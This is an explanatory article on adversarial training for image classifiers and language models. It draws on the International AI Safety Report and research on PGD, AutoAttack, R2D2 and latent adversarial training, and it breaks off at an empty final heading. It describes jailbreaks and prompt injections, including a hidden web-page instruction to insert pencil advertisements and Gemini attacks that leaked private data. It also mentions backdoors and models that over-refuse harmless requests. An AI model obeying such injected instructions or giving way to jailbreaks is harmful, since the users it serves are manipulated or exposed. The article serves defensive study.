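# Adversarial training as a safety method for general-purpose AI, and why no current method guarantees safety

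## The technique and what the International AI Safety Report says about it

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable. Developers build inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model to respond to those inputs properly. AI companies use it on almost all of their leading general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The method stops many known attacks, but neither it nor any other current method produces a safety guarantee. Such a guarantee would be a justified statement that a system will not do a given thing under any input in a stated set, or will do it with at most a stated probability. The International AI Safety Report, a series of scientific reviews that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, repeatedly describes both the method's benefit and the lack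 of a guarantee.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of internet text. This makes it good at imitating human writing. It can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a racist rant, because all three occur in the text and the training objective does not distinguish wanted from unwanted writing.

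The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on far less data, which developers choose to make the model helpful and harmless. Some of this data consists of demonstrations, which are good answers written by people, including polite refusals. The model learns to produce similar answers. Much of the rest is feedback. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters keep preferring a refusal to a set of burglary instructions, the model learns to refuse requests for such instructions.

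A language model's refusals are a learned tendency, strongest on inputs that resemble its fine-tuning data. A conventional program that must keep a file private contains code that checks who is asking, and an engineer can read and test that code. A language model has no such code for refusals, which come from the same numerical parameters as the rest of its output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reports that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were rare in their training data, which is consistent with this account. A written rule against giving burglary instructions would apply equally in Swahili and English, but a learned tendency may not carry over. The report also cites research which found that language models represented refusal internally in a simple way, which made the refusals easy to exploit.

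Fine-tuning also involves very little human oversight compared with the trillions of data points used in pre-training. Bengio warns that it may therefore fail to remove harmful knowledge the model has already absorbed. The model may still contain that knowledge even when it refuses to share it.

Human feedback is an imperfect training signal because people's approval doesn't always match what developers want. The second full International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a chatbot a haiku with the wrong syllable count and gets only praise. Better raters would help with this, but not with the larger problem that even a model trained with a perfect signal can fail in situations its training did not include. In adversarial training, developers try to find some of those situations before an attacker does and add them to the training data.

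### Attacks and red-teaming

An attack is an input designed to make a model behave in a way its developer forbids. Attacks can also target models other than chatbots. For example, a shopper could attack an image classifier by sticking a printed pattern on an avocado so that the self-checkout camera registers it as an onion.

The best-known kind of attack on language models is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Suppose a school's tutoring chatbot may explain and correct but must not write pupils' essays. A pupil who rewords the request until the chatbot writes the essay has jailbroken it.

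In a prompt injection, the instruction comes from a source other than the user, and the user is the victim. Suppose a second pupil asks the chatbot to summarise a web page about volcanoes. The page's owner has hidden an instruction in it for AI models to recommend a certain brand of pencil, and the summary ends with an advertisement for pencils. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues use the term more broadly, to describe giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. This includes jailbreaks, so a success rate for "prompt injection" may cover both kinds of attack.

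Red-teaming means searching for failures by playing the attacker, by hand or with software. Before the school launches its chatbot, it might ask five teachers to spend an afternoon trying to get an essay out of it and to write down every attempt that works. A careful red team begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. A bored pupil with twenty minutes to spare is a different threat from a programmer with a copy of the model's parameters. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) points out that red-teaming shows whether a model can produce some output, but not how often it will do so in real use or how much harm would follow.

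### The two steps

In adversarial training, developers use the red team's findings to train the model. First, they construct attacks that make the model act undesirably, which people can write or an algorithm can generate. Second, they train the model to handle these attacks appropriately. The school's supplier would take each conversation in which the chatbot wrote an essay, replace the essay with the answer the chatbot should have given (an offer to help plan the argument, say) and fine-tune the model on the corrected conversations. This second step can work much like any other fine-tuning. The red team can then attack the new version, and developers use the successful attacks as the next batch of examples.

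Responding "appropriately" can mean more than refusing. The November 2025 update describes the training more narrowly, as teaching the model to resist attacks by refusing inappropriate requests. Refusal suits the case of the pupil who wants an essay, but the pupil with the volcano page made a reasonable request. The chatbot should summarise that page and ignore the hidden sentence, and refusing to read the page at all would be a different kind of failure.

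### Who commissions and writes the reports

The series dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. The UK government's page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives this history and states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. A secretariat at what is now the UK AI Security Institute and staff at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, support the writers.

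An interim report appeared in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts, and the first full report in January 2025 with 96. Two shorter updates followed later that year, the second on safeguards. The second full report came out in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. An advisory panel nominated by countries and by bodies such as the EU and the UN comments on the drafts, as do outside reviewers. Reviewers of the 2026 report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report discusses. The writers have full discretion over the content.

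The reports synthesize existing research and contain no experiments on adversarial training, so their claims are only as strong as the papers they cite. They make no policy recommendations. They are particularly valuable for the breadth of agreement behind them. Contributors to the 2026 report differ on how fast capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become, yet Bengio and colleagues describe a high degree of convergence on the core findings, including that current techniques for managing risk are improving but insufficient.

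### The wording from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Bengio called adversarial training "a principal method" for making models more robust to failures. The January 2025 report calls it "a commonly used technique", the November 2025 update "an important approach", and the 2026 report describes it as "almost ubiquitously used" on state-of-the-art models. These descriptions show that the method was already standard in 2024 and has remained so, but the changes in wording aren't good evidence of a trend because the lead writers changed between reports. The 2026 report contrasts adversarial training with interpretability (analysing a model's internal computations) and formal verification (proving properties of a model mathematically), two approaches that aim at stronger assurance but that developers have so far used little in their products.

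The reports' judgement of how well adversarial training works has changed only slightly. The interim report called it valuable but not sufficient by itself, and noted that adversaries can typically find a way around the safeguards "with low to moderate effort". The full report of January 2025 kept both points. It also repeated the interim report's statement that adversarial training helps improve robustness in state-of-the-art systems, but added "though only to a limited extent". The two later texts call the method "imperfect". Leaving aside the shorter update, all three reports describe a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch known weaknesses and attackers look for new ones.

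The later texts report some progress. The November 2025 update covers new methods for producing adversarial examples at scale and new algorithms for training on them. It also says that prompt injections succeed somewhat less often than before, though still about half the time when the attacker has ten tries. The January 2025 and February 2026 reports each include a table of jailbreaks that worked on earlier systems, with a note that leading models now resist most of them but new ones keep appearing. Adversarial training can fix particular vulnerabilities, and the fixes often last, but attackers still find others.

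The stated purpose of adversarial training has also changed between reports. The interim report places it under robustness to failures in general, whether or not anybody intends them. The January 2025 report separates unexpected failures from deliberate misuse and places adversarial training under misuse, and the November update does the same. The 2026 report restores some of the wider aim by including refusal to cause harm even in unfamiliar contexts in its summary of the method. A model that withstands every attacker could still do harm when given an unusual input that nobody designed as an attack, and a guarantee about the model's behaviour would have to cover such inputs too.

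The interim report makes the most sweeping claims of the four about guarantees. Its chapter on technical methods opens with the conclusion that existing methods "are insufficient to prove that systems are safe". Bengio then writes that no single existing method can provide "full or partial guarantees of safety", and gives this as the reason for layering several safeguards. The section on training adds that no current approach can ensure that general-purpose AI will be harmless in all circumstances. These are three separate claims. Evidence of safety could be strong without amounting to proof, and a method that can't ensure safety in all circumstances might still guarantee it in some. If the second claim is right, however, no single existing method can provide even that partial guarantee.

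By January 2025 the emphasis had moved from proof to practice. The International AI Safety Report states, "No current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions." "Overtly" means that the failures are not limited to exotic cases, but include behaviour that anyone would recognise as forbidden and that developers have trained against from the start. The same section reports that there is no viable way to quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems, and no practical technique for obtaining "even approximate guarantees". This rules out even a weaker guarantee that allows for failure but states its probability. The report also mentions proposals for systems that would be safe by construction, but building them would take significant technological advances and perhaps a different architecture from that of today's models.

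The November 2025 update focuses instead on missing evidence, especially how little has been measured about the effectiveness of safeguards in real use. The 2026 report returns to the general verdict and substantially repeats the 2025 statement, although its wording, that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts", sounds milder. That wording alone could describe safeguards that hold in nearly every context, but the same section adds that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful actions, such as giving users instructions for committing crimes, and that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow.

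Bengio has since said something similar as co-chair of a separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, either on its own or through malicious users. This claim is broader than any in the series about adversarial training, and it comes from his remarks in a press release.

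### The open problems

The four texts also give reasons for the shortfall, most of them in a sentence or two. The interim report raised most of the problems below. The January 2025 report added two, the dependence of harm on context and the particular weakness with images. The 2026 report restated the need for examples and the limits of proofs.

- Developers generally need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it.
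- The number of possible inputs is exponentially large, so no search can cover every type of attack.
- Adversarial training can worsen a model's performance on ordinary inputs, an effect familiar from image models, and it can leave language models less robust to some attacks that were not part of the training.
- Whether an output is harmful can depend on the setting in which someone uses it, and the training process has no access to that setting.
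- Models remain vulnerable after adversarial training, especially when they accept images or other inputs besides text.
- Methods that act on a model's internal states, instead of on its inputs, have shown some promise, but the research is preliminary.
- Mathematical proofs could in theory cover all possible attacks, but nobody can yet produce them for large models, and existing proofs assume that the conditions of testing match the conditions of use.

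## Adversarial training as a worst-case optimisation problem

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, models that give each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Images suit the mathematics better than language does because an image is a list of numbers, so "a small change" has an exact meaning, and because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers combined finding attacks and training on them into a single optimisation problem, in which the developer chooses the model's parameters to keep its errors small even when an attacker picks the worst permitted version of every input.

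### How the idea arose

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that deep networks could be made to mislabel images by changing the images too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. To find one, they looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum was too hard, so they approximated it.

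Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to 0%. The team also trained a small network on a pool of adversarial examples, which they kept replacing with new ones. Its error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a standard penalty on large weights.

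The search was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a much faster one by asking why such tiny changes work. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large change in the total. They argued that deep networks also behave almost linearly, so calculating the harmful direction once should usually be enough. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method.

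Training on these attacks cut one network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size added, and these networks' error rates on the attacks stayed at 86% or higher. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from choosing damaging changes rather than from adding variety to the training images.

Both papers started from a particular attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead defined what a robust model would have to achieve against every attack in a stated set, then worked out how to train towards it. Their formulation comes from robust optimisation, a field they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

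### The objective

Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is a perturbation, the change an attacker makes to $x$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, so it expresses part of the threat model in mathematical form.
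- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $L$ is the loss, a number close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and large when the model is confidently wrong.
- $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$ means the loss under the worst allowed perturbation of this input.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ means the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that the examples come from. In practice developers average over their training data.
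- $\min_{\theta}$ means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

Ordinary training uses the same formula without the maximum, which is why it leaves adversarial examples in place. In their 2018 conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter compare adversarial noise to a needle in a haystack. Natural images almost never land on the points where the loss is high, so a model can have a very low average loss even with such a point right beside every image.

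For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, which is called an $\ell_\infty$ bound. The standard limit on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and knows the model's parameters. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the notes to the same tutorial, explains that the aim is a model that withstands any strategy used by an attacker with full knowledge of it.

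This formulation could also provide a guarantee. If the maximum is small for some input, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on that input, including perturbations that nobody has thought of. Mądry and colleagues rightly emphasise this property, which is far stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks. But it is limited even in theory, because a low average worst-case loss can hide inputs where that loss is high, and the objective does not cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

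### Finding the attack

To use the objective, developers need a way to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, this shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
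3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each round replaces $\delta$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta))\big)$$

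The word "descent" refers to descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. The fast gradient sign method amounts to a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

### Updating the model

The rest of the procedure resembles ordinary training. The developer takes a small batch of examples, runs PGD on each, and calculates the gradient of the loss on each attacked image, this time with respect to the parameters. The developer then averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss on the attacked images. For the next batch, PGD constructs new attacks against the updated model. A fixed collection of attacks would soon become outdated, because each update changes which perturbations are harmful.

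The worst perturbation depends on the parameters, but the update can treat it as fixed because of Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. The theorem implies that if the developer finds the perturbation with the highest loss and calculates the gradient with that perturbation held fixed, a step against that gradient will reduce the worst-case loss.

The theorem assumes that the maximum is found exactly and that the loss function is smooth, but usually neither is true for deep networks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the method still works in practice because the loss on attacked images fell consistently during their training runs. The tutorial notes add that the theorem seems to hold better the closer the search comes to the true maximum.

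The searches require a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as a normal one.

### An example with two numbers

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs and weights $(2, -1)$ gives a point $(x_1, x_2)$ the score $2x_1 - x_2$. It predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The point $(1, 1)$, whose correct label is $+1$, has a score of 1, so the classifier gets it right.

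The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so here it is also 1. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, is about 0.31.

The attacker can now move each coordinate by up to 0.5. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the loss rises when $x_1$ falls and $x_2$ rises. For simplicity, PGD starts from the original point. With a step of 0.3, it moves first to $(0.7, 1.3)$, where the margin is 0.1. The second step leads to $(0.4, 1.6)$, which is outside the allowed square, so the projection brings it back to the corner at $(0.5, 1.5)$, where the margin is $2\times0.5-1.5=-0.5$. The classifier is now wrong, and the loss has risen to about 0.97.

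For the outer update, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked point is about $-0.62\times(0.5, 1.5)$. A gradient descent step of size 1 adds about $(0.31, 0.93)$ to the weights, giving roughly $(2.31, -0.07)$. The attacker's best choice is still the corner at $(0.5, 1.5)$, but the margin there is now about 1.06, so the attack fails.

An ordinary training step of the same size, on the original point, does much less good:

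| | Weights | Margin at (1, 1) | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| After one ordinary step | (2.27, −0.73) | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| After one adversarial step | (2.31, −0.07) | 2.24 | 1.06 | 0.30 |

The sizes of the weights determine how much the attacker can reduce the margin. Before training they add up to 3, so moving each coordinate by 0.5 can reduce the margin by $0.5\times3=1.5$. The ordinary step leaves that total at 3, while the adversarial step shrinks the second weight almost to zero, which lowers the total to about 2.38 and the largest possible reduction in the margin to about 1.19.

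### Why the search gives no guarantee for a deep network

With a linear classifier, nobody has to rely on the search. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the fast gradient sign method is exact in this case, so a formula gives the worst-case margin:

$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant (zero in the example), and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. After the update, the formula gives $2.24-0.5\times2.38$, or about 1.06, the same value as at the corner that PGD found. The classifier is therefore guaranteed to label every point in the square correctly. This guarantee covers only one square around one point, and an attacker who could move each coordinate by 0.95 would succeed again.

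A deep network has no such formula. Its loss, as a function of the perturbation, has many local maxima. PGD climbs towards one of them and stops near it, although a higher one may exist elsewhere in the allowed region. The loss it finds is therefore only a lower bound on the true worst case, and the share of images that survive the attack is an upper bound on the share that would survive every allowed attack. Even when PGD finds no successful attack on an image, one may still exist.

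The tutorial notes describe two alternatives. Exact methods solve the inner problem completely, but they are impractical in training because they would have to solve a large integer program for every example on every pass through the data. Relaxations replace the problem with an easier one that gives an upper bound on the loss. This bound can certify a model as robust, but the approach usually reduces performance.

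Mądry and colleagues knew about the gap and tried to measure how much it matters. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks all had similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. Because the restarts found none, gradient methods are unlikely to find such a peak often, but an attacker needs only one and may use other methods.

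Their experiments include a clear case of a search that was too weak. A CIFAR-10 network trained against the fast gradient sign method classified 95.1% of images correctly under that one-step attack, but 0.0% under PGD with the same limit on the perturbation. Training had reduced the loss that the weak search could find, while the worst-case loss remained very high. Whenever developers minimise a lower bound on the worst-case loss, the model may become harder to search without becoming any safer.

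Weak searches had misled many other researchers too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. They made PGD adjust its own step size and gave it a second loss function to maximise. They also added an attack that uses no gradients, which helps when a network's gradients are so close to zero that the computer rounds them to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network can seem robust when it isn't.

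Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 models from recent papers on defences. In all but one case it found lower robust accuracy (the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack) than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture thus held up fairly well for their own model, and Croce and Hein describe adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. Even so, 47.04% was too high, and no test of this kind can establish that 44.04% is the true figure.

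### What the work on CIFAR-10 has achieved

CIFAR-10 is a very favourable setting for adversarial training because the images are tiny, they fall into only ten classes, and researchers share a definition of an allowed attack. Mądry and colleagues' best adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 95.2% and 3.5%. They called the improvement significant "but still far from satisfactory".

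The public leaderboard RobustBench shows the progress since then, using AutoAttack and any stronger result that researchers report. It lists a robust accuracy of 0.0% for a standard model and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. The leading model, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), reaches 73.71%, and 93.68% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Robust models are also less accurate than standard models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 82–94% for robust models on CIFAR-10, against 99.44% for leading standard models.

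Scores have risen by almost 30 points, but attacks still succeed on more than a quarter of the images. When the record was 71%, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* called the state of the art "still far from satisfactory", the same words Mądry and colleagues had used. The scores are also provisional, because a new attack can lower them. RobustBench's second-placed model scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a modified attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

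Much of the gain came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model with 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs to predict the effect of further scaling. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. These predictions are extrapolated from much smaller runs, and a better training method or architecture could change them.

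The predicted ceiling of 90% led the team to examine the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their model. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them, and the team judged 727 invalid because the attack had erased the original object or made it look like something else. If people could label all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy under attack would also be about 90%. However, three colleagues are a small sample, and the images they judged were designed to fool a network rather than people.

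If the finding is right, part of the shortfall comes from the definition of $\mathcal{S}$. The 8-out-of-255 limit was meant to allow only changes that preserve the correct label, but it also allows some that alter what the picture shows. On those images, the objective penalises the model for a reasonable answer. Excluding them raises the leading model's robust accuracy to 79.49%, still well below the 96.46% that the team estimates for people.

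## How language models are trained against attacks

Text has no equivalent of the numerical limit on pixel changes, such as 8 out of 255, that researchers can debate for attacks on CIFAR-10 images. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can change a token only by replacing it with another. Projected gradient descent attacks an image by changing every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, but it cannot take such small steps in text because there is no token partway between "cat" and "car".

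Counting edited words is also a poor way to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. Deleting "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning, while a translation into Swahili keeps the meaning even though every word changes. No limit on the number of edits would therefore allow every rewording of a request and exclude all text with a different meaning.

Adversarial training also has a different goal for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly. For jailbreaks, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the central requirement is to avoid harmful output, whichever prompt triggers it. Developers therefore need a way to judge free-form answers, and they usually use a second language model to score them. Because a language model writes one token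 at a time, an answer can also start with a refusal and shift to compliance, or the reverse.

### The objective for text

The min-max objective from image classification carries over in principle. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\big[h(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

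Here $x$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of attacks an adversary could build from it, and $h(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer $y$ gives real help with the request and 0 otherwise. The outer brackets contain the probability that the model helps under the worst attack.

Nobody can list $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and developers learn the value of $h$ only after the model has finished an answer and a judge has read it. In practice they usually pick one harmful answer $y^-$ and one safe answer $y^+$ and train on the probabilities of those two texts:

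$$\log p_\theta(y^-\mid\tilde{x})-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid\tilde{x})+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

- The attacker looks for an $\tilde{x}$ that makes the first two terms as large as possible. The developer then changes the parameters $\theta$ to make the whole expression small.
- Lowering $\log p_\theta(y^-\mid\tilde{x})$ makes the harmful answer less likely under attack. Researchers call this the "away" loss.
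- Raising $\log p_\theta(y^+\mid\tilde{x})$ makes the safe answer more likely. This is the "toward" loss.
- The last term compares the model with $\theta_0$, its parameters before the training, on an ordinary request $x'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both versions give every answer the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

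Without a term that preserves ordinary answers, a model can reach a low loss by refusing every request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the model Llama-3-8B on refusals for one round. They tested it on 250 prompts from the XSTest benchmark, which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The original model answered 80% of them. After fine-tuning, it answered 40% when the training included such a term and 1% when it didn't.

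### One request through a round of training

For the pupil who wanted a summary of the volcano page, the safe answer $y^+$ is a plain summary, and the harmful answer $y^-$ is a summary that ends with an advertisement for pencils. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume these are the only two answers the model can give.

1. The supplier runs the model on the untouched page. It writes the plain summary with probability 0.98, so the first two terms of the loss come to $\ln 0.02-\ln 0.98$, or about −3.9.
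2. An attacking program may rewrite one paragraph of the page. It tries a version, reads the model's answer and tries again. Eventually it finds a version that produces the advertisement 70% of the time, which raises the two terms to about 0.85.
3. A checker confirms that the program changed only the permitted paragraph, and that the page still contains enough about volcanoes for an honest summary.
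4. The supplier updates the parameters on the attacked page, raising the probability of the plain summary. Suppose the advertisement now appears 10% of the time. The two terms fall to about −2.2.
5. Another pupil asks which pencil to buy for technical drawing. The original model named a brand with probability 0.9, but after the update it does so with probability 0.6. The divergence is about 0.23, and the supplier's next update has to bring it down again.
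6. The attacking program starts on the new model. Its best version now works only one time in ten, so it has to look for another.

The methods below differ mainly in the second step. In the fourth step, some developers fine-tune the model on a written answer, while others let it write its own answer and reward it for good behaviour.

### Collecting attacks

The simplest approach, which the school's supplier took, is to collect attacks that work and fine-tune the model on corrected answers. This takes little computing power, but it relies on future attacks resembling the collected ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, warns that such collections are small and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them, remaining vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for the particular defence.

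Google DeepMind used a large automated version of this approach for its Gemini 2.5 models. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the team first generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email. Three attack programs then searched for hidden instructions that made the model leak private data, and the team used the successful ones to generate many thousands more.

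The team also needed good answers for all the attacked conversations. They had the model write these answers with a warning added to its prompt, then discarded any in which the attack still worked. They then fine-tuned the model to answer the same way without the warning. Using the model's own answers kept the training data close to how the model already wrote, which reduced the risk of making it worse at other things. They combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which needs no written answers.

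On 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against the older Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When the team ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself, the results depended on the kind of attack. The success rate of a search that produces random-looking tokens fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in an email scenario and from 98.6% to zero in a calendar scenario. The rate for TAP, an attack program that writes in natural language, fell from 99.8% to 53.6% with email but only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar, a tool the team had left out of the training data. Because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. The team thinks this greater capability partly explains why the success rate of natural-language attacks fell less.

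### Searching with gradients

A developer with access to the model's parameters can compute attacks during training instead of collecting them. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with the benchmark HarmBench in 2024, does this by optimising strings of tokens. It uses gradients to pick candidate replacements for individual tokens, then runs the model to see which ones make a given harmful answer more likely. The resulting strings tend to look like gibberish. R2D2 keeps a pool of them and improves them as the model changes, so it doesn't have to start each search from scratch.

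Testing so many candidates inside a training loop is still slow. The method also depends on the model's learned resistance to gibberish carrying over to fluent requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) avoided the discrete search by attacking embeddings instead of tokens. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. These numbers can change by any amount, so the developer can run much the same gradient search on them as on the pixels of an image. Most of the embeddings this search reaches don't correspond to any word, so nobody could type them. Training on them rests on the assumption that a model which withstands them will also withstand real text. Hu and colleagues report that the method needs orders of magnitude less computation than training on token strings, and their own version cut the success rate of optimised strings against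 Llama-3-8B from 39% to 4%. They limited the number of search steps but not how far an embedding could move, because they preferred not to tune the distance limit $\varepsilon$ that is so important for images.

Latent adversarial training moves the search deeper, into the hidden states that the model computes between its input and its output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part $f$ and a later part $g$ and solve

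$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training would use $g(f(x_i+\delta_i))$ instead. With $\delta_i$ outside $f$, the attacker alters the model's hidden state $f(x_i)$ rather than the input $x_i$. Casper and colleagues expect no real attacker to have this access. But they hypothesize that hidden states represent concepts in a compressed form, so a failure that would take an extremely unlikely prompt to trigger may take only a small change to the hidden state. The developer can then train against that failure without knowing the prompt. However, some hidden states cannot arise from any real input, and effort spent on those may be wasted.

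They chose which layer to perturb by trial, and a fairly early one worked best in language models. As a control, they also trained models with random changes of the same size to the hidden states. The benefits varied a lot between tasks. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they tested 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They scored each method on its trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones, and the improvement from latent training was 68% greater than from ordinary adversarial training. With a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage over perturbing embeddings was 1.1%. They also used latent training to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

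In those experiments, the attacker simply made the model's loss as high as possible. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) aimed at a chosen harmful answer instead, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, write as

$$\epsilon^*=\arg\max_{\epsilon}\,\log p_\theta\Big(y^-\;\Big|\;x,\;h_s+\lambda\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2}\Big)$$

where $h_s$ is the hidden state at layer $s$ and $\lambda$ now sets the size of the push. The outer update trains the model to refuse while the push is in place. A related method, refusal feature adversarial training, needs no search. It subtracts the average hidden state on harmful prompts from the average on harmless ones, and uses the difference to make a harmful request register as harmless. This is very cheap, but it assumes that jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing a single internal signal of refusal.

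### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

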